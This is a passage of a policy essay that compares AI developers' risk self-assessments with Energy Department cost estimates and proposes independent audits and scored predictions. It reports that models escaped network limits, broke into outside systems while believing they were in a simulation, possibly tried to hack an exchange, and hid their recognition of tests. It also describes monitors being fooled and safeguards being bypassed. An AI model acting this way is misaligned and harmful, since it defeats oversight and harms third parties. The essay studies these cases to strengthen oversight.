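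For the most serious dangers, developers have sometimes assumed their models were more capable than tests had shown. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Similarly, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. By 18 August it required its strictest security for work on the model, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Those rules had been in place for at least two weeks when OpenAI confirmed its suspicion on 1 September after further tests.

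OpenAI also looked for the worst case before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter. Its staff retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology and hacking. Outside reviewers recommended changes to the method, and OpenAI adopted some of them, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The reviewers did not run the experiment themselves, so they improved OpenAI's estimate but did not produce a second one to compare it with.

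Company leaders don't seem to underrate AI in general. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) were furthest off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts also expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly more than occurred.

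But a forecast of progress only concerns how soon a model will be able to do something, while an estimate of risk also depends on whether filters will hold and how many people will misuse the model. The incentives are also different. Predicting rapid progress may help a leader attract investors and staff, but reporting a serious danger may mean having to delay a product. The same person could easily overestimate progress and underestimate risk.

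### Safeguards that were weaker than their owners thought

The clearest errors concern safeguards. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its most advanced models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. After its agents attacked Hugging Face that month, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and added controls. In August, it wrote that it had designed these controls so that no single breach would give a model unauthorized access to the internet.

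On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the model kept running for another two and a half hours. An automatic shutdown that should have stopped it failed. The August rules required staff who received a top-priority alert to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule applied, the model ran for five times as long after the alert as it should have.

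OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. By November it had cut off live internet access for this training and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The known damage from the September breach was slight, but Kahn also reported that Transluce, an independent research group, had found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend.

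Anthropic's error lasted much longer. In May 2025 it introduced filters to block help with biological weapons, but they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. Constantin reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the gap lasted until April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged, so the logs did not show the gap. Many of the firms that supplied the contractors could not have screened out even a fairly unskilled attacker.

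Anthropic later used one of its models to review everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the model. There is therefore little evidence of misuse, despite the enormous gap in protection. Anthropic still raised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

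Anthropic had first applied these same filters as a precaution. It was cautious about what its model could do but wrong about whom the filters covered.

Government testers have also found weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. However, its experts needed about 10 minutes to do so for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute's US counterpart had found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Neither the developers nor the institutes published a prediction of how long the defences would last, so it is hard to know how much anyone overrated them.

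Some safeguards have instead been too strict. In August 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests because too many blocks were false alarms, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It kept the blocks on sensitive fields such as virology. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to loosen the filters, since they annoyed paying customers, so the change doesn't prove that the original filters were too strict. But a company that always underestimated danger would probably not have started with such strict ones.

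### How much harm would follow?

Anthropic has repeatedly estimated the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk from the company's models at the time to be very low but not fully negligible. METR examined the full report and agreed.

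METR agreed again in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, but with more reservations. METR (2026) thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught, and suspected the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

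In August Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". The new rating covered newer models, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in hacking tests. In those incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, where it broke into other organizations' systems.

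Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three such incidents in July. That search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model METR reviewed in March. It happened in testing, so METR was still right that public use had gone well. But neither Anthropic nor METR knew about the incident when they agreed that the risk was very low.

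The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5, which testers had deliberately given internet access, took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to habits the company had described in earlier system cards, such as a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic therefore seems to have known about the behaviour but underestimated what it could lead to.

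The Uranium Processing Facility went 59% over its baseline, but the size of Anthropic's correction from "very low" to "low" is unclear because neither term is defined by a number. Anthropic could now think a catastrophe is twice as likely as it did before, or a hundred times as likely.

METR's review of the new rating was also more limited than its March review, for which it had seen an unredacted report and other material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected better terms in future.

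On biological weapons, developers may have overestimated how much their models helped novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models or the internet alone. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

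With only four or five finishers in each group, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly. Still, the trial gives no sign that developers understated this danger in mid-2025, when both Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to apply stronger biological safeguards. It is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

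Records of misuse are also fairly reassuring. In a September report, Anthropic (2026) described malicious operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at biological misuse. Only one of the operations involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. But a company can count only the misuse it detects, and until April Anthropic kept no record of the contractor traffic its filters would have flagged.

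### What could an outsider check about Mythos 5.2?

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, which covers models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic based this judgment partly on an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems and expert graders scored their reports.

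Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards, quoted the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

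Mowshowitz agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but wanted to know what score would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. The estimated working time had risen by almost 80% since Opus 5.5, while feasibility remained poor, and readers cannot tell how much weight Anthropic gave either result. If the next model scores 5 out of 10 for feasibility, Anthropic could reasonably decide that it has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't.

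He also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic shares some of this concern. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation, in its discussion of misalignment, that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

An outsider such as Mowshowitz can check whether the published numbers support the conclusion and whether they have risen since the last model. He can't check whether the teams got the model to perform as well as it can, whether the graders were too strict, or whether Anthropic left out a more worrying result. His agreement is a second opinion on Anthropic's evidence, so it would be worth little if that evidence were wrong.

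Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, similarly distinguishes producing facts from analysing them. An evaluator who tests a model produces a new fact, while METR's review of a risk report mainly analyses facts that the company supplied. Shlegeris also distinguishes assessors who publish their evidence, so that readers can argue with it, from those who see the evidence in private and publish only a conclusion, which readers have to take on trust.

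Publishing more would help only up to a point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that many of the relevant details should stay confidential and need experts to interpret them. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they think nobody can yet audit at either of the top two.

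Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, which a doubling in the speed of AI progress can trigger. Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about this threshold and wrote that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

This is closer to a real test of Anthropic's judgement, because METR made its own estimate. But the estimate is inconclusive, because 1.9 is just below 2 and the range extends well above 2. It may also measure something slightly different, since faster research inside one company doesn't necessarily mean equally faster progress. METR's tests of the previous version, Mythos 5.1, had been consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated research was low.

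### Has anyone shown a one-sided error?

Nobody has shown that developers understate their overall risk. The evidence for a one-sided error is strongest for safeguards:

| Subject | First judgement | Later finding | Direction of the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's network controls, August 2026 | No single breach would give internet access | A model reached a public chatbot | Too low a risk |
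| Anthropic's biology filters, from May 2025 | Filters protected its models | Off for contractors for 11 months | Too low a risk |
| Misalignment in Anthropic's models | Very low, and METR agreed | Low | Probably too low a risk |
| Astra's hacking ability | Possibly Critical | Critical | None, because safeguards came first |
| Claude Fable 5's biology blocks | Strict blocks needed | Cut by about 85% | Probably too high a risk |
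| Help for biology novices, mid-2025 | Might be substantial | No significant gain in a small trial | Unclear, possibly too high a risk |
| Automated research with Mythos 5.2 | Threshold not crossed | Outside estimate of 1.9, possibly 3, against a threshold of 2 | Disputed |

These cases are not a fair sample. Companies investigate when a model escapes, and journalists report it, but nobody writes an incident report when a control works better than expected. GAO's samples had a milder version of this problem, because some projects qualified only by overrunning. But GAO could at least count the projects that met their estimates, while nobody has published how many of the controls AI developers relied on worked.

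The cases still justify checking safeguards separately from capabilities. Both companies believed they had protections that were actually missing or incomplete, and Anthropic took eleven months to find out. On capabilities, the public record contains more examples of developers being cautious than of developers underrating their models, with automated research as a possible exception. But most of those examples come from the developers themselves.

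To test for bias, developers would have to write down predictions before outsiders check them. A developer could, for example, state a length of time that it is 90% sure its filters will withstand an expert attack, or a score that it is 90% sure an outside team could not get its model to exceed. If its judgement is sound, about one prediction in ten should prove too optimistic, or about four in 40 independent tests. Luck would be a poor explanation for 12 or more, because the chance of that many would be less than 1 in 2,000.

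The tests would have to include ordinary models and safeguards as well as those already under suspicion, and someone would have to publish every result. Developers should also predict how often their filters will block harmless requests, so that the tests could detect excessive caution. This would show whether developers are too confident about the parts of their assessments that outsiders can test, though it would not measure the chance of a catastrophe.

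Some of the necessary access may now exist. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules for publishing results and settling disputes. METR has already done similar work at Anthropic. Its June progress report (METR, 2026) describes how one of its researchers disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but concludes that current models would find this very hard. If Anthropic had first recorded how long it expected the monitors to last, that exercise would have supplied one of the 40 results.

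## Which parts of the comparison hold, and which fail?

There is no proof that AI developers understate their risks, so the Energy Department's cost record is useful evidence about them only where contractors and AI developers work under similar conditions. Some of those conditions match closely. The biggest difference is that a cost estimate can be checked against the final cost when a construction project ends, while there may never be an outcome to check a risk estimate against.

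### What the two assessors share

Site contractors and AI developers both gain from approval, which gives the contractor a project to run and the developer a product to sell. The developer's motive is probably stronger, because a delay may let a competitor release first, whereas a site contractor has no rival waiting to build the same plant. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a release date.

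Contractors and AI developers also both know more than their overseers. Site contractors write the estimates, and GAO noted in 2010 that the department had too few cost estimators of its own to oversee them. The gap is wider in AI because the department owns its sites and can demand the drawings, while most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have. Published results don't close the gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that companies often give results from privately built tests with little documentation.

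The comparison is weaker for new technology. A plutonium plant may have no close predecessor, while a new AI model usually has one that is only months older and was tested in similar ways. This should make the model easier to assess, unless its abilities have improved sharply, which is when the assessment matters most. When data are lacking, both contractors and AI developers rely on expert judgement. GAO warned that the light source team's reliance on it introduced bias, even though the team knew such machines well.

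Contractors and AI developers can both choose convenient assumptions. In a 2026 report on the Energy Department's clean-up office, GAO found that contractors had influenced how the office defined the finished state of their own work, under 57 orders worth nearly $20 billion. AI developers have more freedom, since they write their own thresholds and decide how hard to test.

### Twenty releases without a catastrophe

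Suppose a developer has released 20 models and none has led to a catastrophe. If every release carries the same risk p, and the releases are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)²⁰. At 95% confidence, the highest risk compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The record is therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 14% per release, or one in seven. To support a figure of one in a thousand, the developer would need

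n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

releases without a catastrophe. At 20 releases a year, that would take 150 years.

The 14% is an upper limit and shouldn't be treated as the likely risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits to be cautious can backfire when the limits are used in a later decision. They recommend combining the record with whatever else is known. But with so few releases, the answer depends mostly on what people believed beforehand. Under one common method of updating, someone who started with a risk of 1 in 1,000 would now put it at 1 in 1,020, and someone who started at 1 in 20 would put it at 1 in 40, so their estimates would still differ by a factor of about 25.

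The 14% estimate also depends on releases being alike and independent, and both assumptions are doubtful. Newer models can do more than older ones. If each release were 20% riskier than the one before, the same clean record would be compatible with a risk of about 44% for the latest model. Models from one company also share training methods and filters, so a flaw in those would affect many of them at once. Some harm may take years to appear, in which case the most recent releases have hardly been tested.

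This difference makes a developer's self-assessment less trustworthy than a cost estimate. A contractor whose plant costs twice the estimate will eventually have to explain why. But a developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per release, when it is really 1 in 100, has an 82% chance of getting through 20 releases without a catastrophe that would reveal the error.

Tests supply far more trials than releases do, but how much a perfect test record shows can depend on whether an AI agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four steps that an agent must complete in order. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails every time. If any failure in real use would send the agent back to the beginning, this record supports, with 97.5% confidence, the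 claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent could keep its progress after a failure, the same record would support that claim for only ten attempts.

Both results also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the test, and the test record can't establish that.

### Models that recognise a test

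A model may behave differently during a test, whereas the price of concrete doesn't depend on whether anyone is estimating it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results for Claude Opus 4.6 from the UK AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that it had done so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers searched more than 2,700 test transcripts and found no model reasoning about deliberately doing badly, though a few noticed the test and acted differently. The search covered models from 2025 or earlier and could catch only what they wrote down. By May 2026, Apollo Research had written in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* that models' recognition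 of tests was increasingly affecting tests for behaviour such as deception.

If a model behaves misleadingly in tests, both self-assessment and independent assessment become less reliable. An independent cost team can avoid the contractor's mistake by starting from the actual cost of another plant, but an independent team testing a model may see the same misleading behaviour that the developer saw.

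### Words instead of dollars

Anyone can calculate the difference between a cost estimate and the final bill because both are in dollars, but many capability thresholds have no unit. OpenAI defines a "High" capability as one that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Two honest experts could test the same model and disagree about whether it meets that description. A developer can also reinterpret the phrase later, while a contractor that estimated $680 million can't claim that it meant $900 million.

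Test scores don't supply the missing unit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers have little guidance on how to infer a model's risk from its capabilities. A cost estimator in the same position would have an accurate count of the pipes but no prices for them.

Vague thresholds therefore make self-assessments harder to check. They also make the remedy harder to copy, because two teams can't reconcile totals that neither has produced.

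### Who pays, and who can refuse?

The Energy Department is its contractors' customer, so it can reject a project, and Congress can stop funding one, as it did with the Super Collider. An AI developer gets most of its money from investors and private customers, so a government can't usually block a release by withholding money. Congress could require independent cost estimates as a condition of the department's funding, but an equivalent requirement for AI developers would need new regulation or their consent.

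Governments do buy AI, and they could use their purchases to influence developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) suggests that governments buy only AI that meets a minimum standard for safeguards. This would affect a developer only as much as it wanted government business.

Mistakes also harm different people. When a cost estimate is too low, taxpayers cover the difference, and their representatives, who approved the project, have to find the money. The victims of an AI-assisted attack would mostly be people who had no say in the model's release, perhaps in another country. The assessor doesn't bear most of the loss in either case. But the department expects to pay for overruns, which gives it a reason to question the estimate. It can also abandon a half-built plant and save the rest of the money, while nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

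Legal liability and reputation are good reasons to expect more care from AI developers than from site contractors, at least about harms that a court could trace to a particular model. The government reimburses a contractor's cost overruns, whereas an AI company would have to pay damages itself and could lose customers.

Liability is weaker against the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is considering a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage:

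expected harm to everyone = 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

expected loss to the company = 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion.

If the release would earn $2 billion, it is profitable for the company but a bad bargain for everyone else. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what standard of care courts will apply to companies that deploy advanced AI, and that some insurers do not cover harm from AI at all.

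Reputation has a similar weakness. Distrust spreads to competitors, as it did after the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, so a careless developer would bear only part of the damage to the industry's standing. Boeing had a lot to lose from a crash, yet Brundage and his colleagues blame commercial pressure and excessive self-certification for the 737 MAX crashes.

### Months instead of years

An independent cost team may have months to study a project that will take a decade to build. AI developers release models months apart and change them between releases, for instance by adding a tool or loosening a filter. Brundage and his colleagues say an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

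Tests also become outdated quickly. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest simulated network the UK institute had built to test hacking ability.

A single independent estimate suits a baseline that should last for years, but an estimate of a model's risks would soon be out of date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) instead recommends that outsiders assess risks continuously, with the same access as the developer's own risk staff, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

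One advantage of AI's faster pace is that developers can check their predictions more often. Estimators of long projects seldom find out how wrong they were, but a developer that releases a model every three months and records its predictions each time could compare 40 sets of predictions with results in ten years.

| Feature | Does the comparison hold? | What it means for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor gains from approval | Yes | Self-assessment probably less trustworthy |
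| Assessor knows more than the overseer | Yes | Less trustworthy, and the remedy is harder to copy |
| First-of-a-kind technology | Partly | Easier to assess, unless abilities jump |
| Assessor chooses the assumptions | Yes | Less trustworthy |
| Known final outcome | No | Less trustworthy |
| Common unit | Often not | Less trustworthy, and the remedy is harder to copy |
| Subject unaffected by the assessment | No | Less trustworthy, and the remedy is harder to copy |
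| Overseer is the customer | Usually not | The remedy is harder to copy |
| Overseer pays for mistakes | Mostly not | Less pressure to question the assessment |
| Assessor protected from losses | Less than a site contractor | Favours the developer, except for the largest harms |
| Years between decisions | No | The remedy is harder to copy, but lessons could come sooner |

### Predictions that outsiders can score

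Developers can't score their estimates of catastrophe, but they can score predictions about smaller things that those estimates depend on.

The easiest are benchmark results and the dates on which models reach particular abilities. Suppose that in June one developer gave a 20% chance that some model would beat the UK institute's hardest network by the end of the year, and another gave 70%. A standard score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1:

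first developer = (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64

second developer = (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

Lower is better. One question shows very little, but over dozens of them a developer that keeps underestimating its models would stand out.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes forecasting tournaments of this kind, on events 6 to 24 months away. It describes an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. By the second year the AI experts had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that some forecasters learn when they see their results.

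Benchmarks are less stable than dollars, however. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones and became an audit of the data. The scales of some benchmarks had changed between versions, testers had changed their procedures, and many of the results came from a few sources. A prediction is worth scoring only if it specifies the version of the test, the tools the model may use and the computing budget.

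Hours of expert time, which the UK institute uses, are one possible unit for predicting how well a safeguard will hold. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, uses dollars. It measures how much an attacker would have to spend to find a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. In July 2026 it tested four models under the same conditions. Grok 4.5 failed in every field for $58, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for under $300. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times as much as for Grok.

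These prices apply to an unskilled attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and an expert would probably do better. Still, they provide a roughly common unit for comparing safeguards. If all four developers had published a predicted price beforehand, anyone could now see which had been overconfident.

Incident rates are harder to use. In October the UK institute described its own incident, in which agents acted against real people during a hacking test, as one of several across the sector (*AISI's Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A developer could predict how many such incidents it will have per million test runs, but the number it reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. If ten incidents occur in one year and monitors catch 30% of them, the developer reports three. If only six occur the next year but better monitors catch 80%,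 it reports about five, and safety seems to have got worse. The developer would have to state its search method along with its prediction, and outsiders would have to check how many planted incidents that method finds.

A developer could predict all of these well and still be wrong about catastrophe. Buck Shlegeris argues that the current risks will probably look inconsequential until shortly before they become severe, so years of good scores might come from a period when little could go wrong. Bad scores would be more informative, because a developer that regularly overrates its filters gives outsiders little reason to trust its estimate of something much harder to predict.

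### What a public record would add

Cost estimators use past projects to correct new estimates. According to GAO's *The Four Characteristics of a Reliable Cost Estimate*, an accurate estimate is based on a historical record of estimates and actual experience from comparable programmes. Suppose a database shows that the typical nuclear plant cost 1.4 times its estimate. An official who receives a $500 million estimate for a new plant can expect it to cost about $700 million, without knowing what will go wrong.

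A public record of AI predictions would work the same way. If safeguards had typically lasted a quarter as long as their developers predicted, a regulator could read a new prediction of 40 hours as about 10. The record would have to include the safeguards that lasted as long as predicted, or the correction would be too large.

It should also include the reason for each miss. GAO's *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process* recommends examining why final costs differ from estimates, because the reasons help with later estimates. A filter that fails because somebody switched it off needs a different correction from one that fails against a new kind of attack.

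The Energy Department's experience suggests that such a record won't appear quickly. GAO reported in 2010 that the department had planned to finish a database of past costs by June 2009, then postponed it to May 2010. The clean-up office had started its own database, with actual costs from two projects. In June 2026 that office was still loading historical data on project changes into a newer system, according to GAO. The department needed only data about its own projects, whereas an AI record would need competing companies to publish their mistakes.

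Some developers would refuse to give predictions. If refusing carries no penalty, the developers with the worst results have the most reason to refuse. But Shlegeris recalls that some Google DeepMind staff found AI Lab Watch's ratings of developers less credible when the site marked Google down on security for disclosing little. Whoever keeps the record could avoid both problems by listing the prediction as missing and letting buyers, insurers and regulators decide how to interpret that.

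## What would an independent estimate of an AI model's risk involve?

In an independent estimate, a second team would test the same model from scratch and settle on its own result before comparing it with the developer's. Good independent cost estimates are done in the same order. Outside testers already do parts of this for AI models, but none of the main safety frameworks or laws requires all of it.

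### One model, two teams

A second cost team prices the same building from the same drawings. Similarly, an AI developer would give the outside team access to the exact version of the model it plans to release, and a deployment plan that lists the model's users, tools and filters. A new tool or a looser filter can change what the system does, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to confirm that customers get the version the auditors tested. The team also needs a version without filters or refusal training, because a refusal gives little evidence of the model's knowledge.

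The outside team then picks its own tests and tries for itself to draw out the model's full capabilities. The developer has to promise not to look at the team's private questions or train on them, because otherwise its next model may have learned the answers.

The outside team and the developer each write down their results before seeing the other's, and leave them with someone neither side controls. Otherwise one side might shift its figure towards the other's, as can happen with cost estimates. The outside team should also record in advance which tests will count, a practice scientists call pre-registration, so that it can't pick the most striking ones afterwards.

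The two teams then compare results and explain the difference in writing. The developer may point out factual errors, such as a wrongly configured tool, but the outside team decides whether to change its figure. The document shows the original figure next to any revision. Both results go to whoever decides whether to release the model. Since that is usually the developer's management, the board and any regulator should get the same document at the same time.

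A test score is only part of a risk estimate. The outside team would also attack the filters to see how long they hold, and it would judge how many people might misuse the model and how much harm they could do. Nobody can measure either of these last two before release. If each team gives a separate range for each part, the decision-maker can at least tell whether the teams disagree about a measurement or about a guess.

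Developers would object that an independent estimate delays release. Suppose the developer's own tests take four weeks, the outside team's take six, and comparing the results takes one. If the outside team starts only when the developer has finished, the release slips by seven weeks. If both start together, it slips by three. A company could still lose its lead over a competitor in three weeks, though not if the competitor has to follow the same rule. Minor updates would need a shorter check, and Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new assessment.

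### Why a review isn't enough

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check the developer's tests and reasoning, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods. An independent estimate is a kind of robustness assessment.

Assessors can confirm a developer's findings in several ways. They may rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, which can expose coding mistakes, biased grading or results that depend on the exact wording of a question. They may instead study the design of the tests and ask, for example, whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or just skill at puzzles. The Forum notes that studying the design can't catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test. Or they may examine the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe, as METR did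 when it reviewed Anthropic's reports.

A safeguard may not work the way its documentation describes. Anthropic believed its biology filters covered its models, so a reviewer reading its safety case would probably have believed it too. Someone who sent test requests through the contractors' platforms could have found the gap in an afternoon.

Not every robustness assessment is an independent estimate, because the Forum's definition includes work by a developer's own staff if they are separate enough from the people who ran the original tests. The Forum also suggests giving outside attackers a list of known weaknesses so that they don't waste time rediscovering them. This helps them find new weaknesses, but they can then no longer measure how long an attacker without the list would need. They could take that measurement first and ask for the list afterwards.

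Reviews cost less than full independent estimates, and the Forum thinks limited confirmation may be enough for models that are far from a dangerous threshold. But developers measure that distance with their own tests, and a model that scores 10% when a less skilled team tests it might score 30% with a better team. A random sample of low-scoring models should therefore also get a full independent estimate.

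Buck Shlegeris is more sceptical about outside testing and suspects that third parties should produce only a small share of the facts that matter to a risk assessment, with the company reporting the rest. Shlegeris also doubts that one organization should both test models and analyse the overall risk, because the two jobs require such different skills. An independent estimate can allow for both points if outside testers measure only the few results on which a release depends and a different group weighs those results together with the company's evidence.

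### Thirty per cent or forty-five?

A safety framework might set a threshold at 40% success on 200 research tasks, such as finding the fault in a failed training run. The developer's staff might find that the model succeeds on 60 tasks, or 30%, and conclude that it is below the threshold. An outside team that has not seen this result might find that it succeeds on 90, or 45%.

The teams run the model under each other's conditions to find out why. The outside team had written better tools for searching and running code, which account for 8 points. It had also given the model more computing time, which accounts for 5. The last 2 points come from grading, because the developer had marked four correct solutions as wrong:

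30 + 8 + 5 + 2 = 45%.

A review of the developer's figure would have missed most of this. Assessors who reran the test with the developer's tools and time limit would have got about 30% again. They could have raised the result to 32% by checking the grading. An expert who read the test design might have noticed that the tools were basic and the time short, but could not have said whether this lowered the score by one point or twenty. The model would have stayed below the threshold in all of these reviews.

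With both results and the explanation, the decision-maker can see what the release depends on. The grading correction is hard to dispute, and a determined user might well pay for the extra computing time. If the decision-maker accepts the extra computing time but not the better tools, the model scores 37%, below the threshold. If the decision-maker accepts the tools but not the computing time, it scores 40% and reaches the threshold. So the important question is whether users could build such tools, and they probably could if the outside team needed only two weeks.

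This reasoning assumes that the two improvements simply add up. They may instead reinforce each other, since a model with good tools can make more use of extra time. The scores below all include the grading correction:

| Tools | Computing time | Score if the effects add up | Score if they reinforce each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's | Developer's | 32% | 32% |
| Outside team's | Developer's | 40% | 37% |
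| Developer's | Outside team's | 37% | 34% |
| Outside team's | Outside team's | 45% | 45% |

In the last column, better tools add 5 points without extra computing time and 11 with it, an average of 8. Extra computing time adds 2 points without better tools and 8 with them, an average of 5. A summary that gives only these averages therefore fits both columns, although better tools alone reach the threshold in only one of them. The written account should give all four scores.

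The higher of the two scores should normally stand, whichever team produced it, unless the grading was too generous or the model had seen the answers. Averaging the developer's 30% and the outside team's 45% would be a mistake, because the result, 37.5%, is below the threshold although the model has already scored higher. If the outside team had measured only 20%, the developer's 30% would still be the better estimate. With cost estimates, by contrast, an official who receives figures of $680 million and $790 million might sensibly choose one in between.

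Luck also affects the score. If the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind is 45%, it would still score below 40% on a fresh set of 200 tasks about 7% of the time. The outside team should report this uncertainty, and a framework with a sharp threshold needs a rule for results close to it.

### When both teams miss the danger

Two matching low scores could give false reassurance. Say that each team has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But the teams may share a blind spot, for example because the model recognises tests and holds back in front of both. If a shared cause of this kind fools both teams 10% of the time, each team needs only an 11.1% chance of a separate mistake in the remaining cases to reach the same 20% overall. The chance that both miss the ability is then

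0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111² ≈ 11%,

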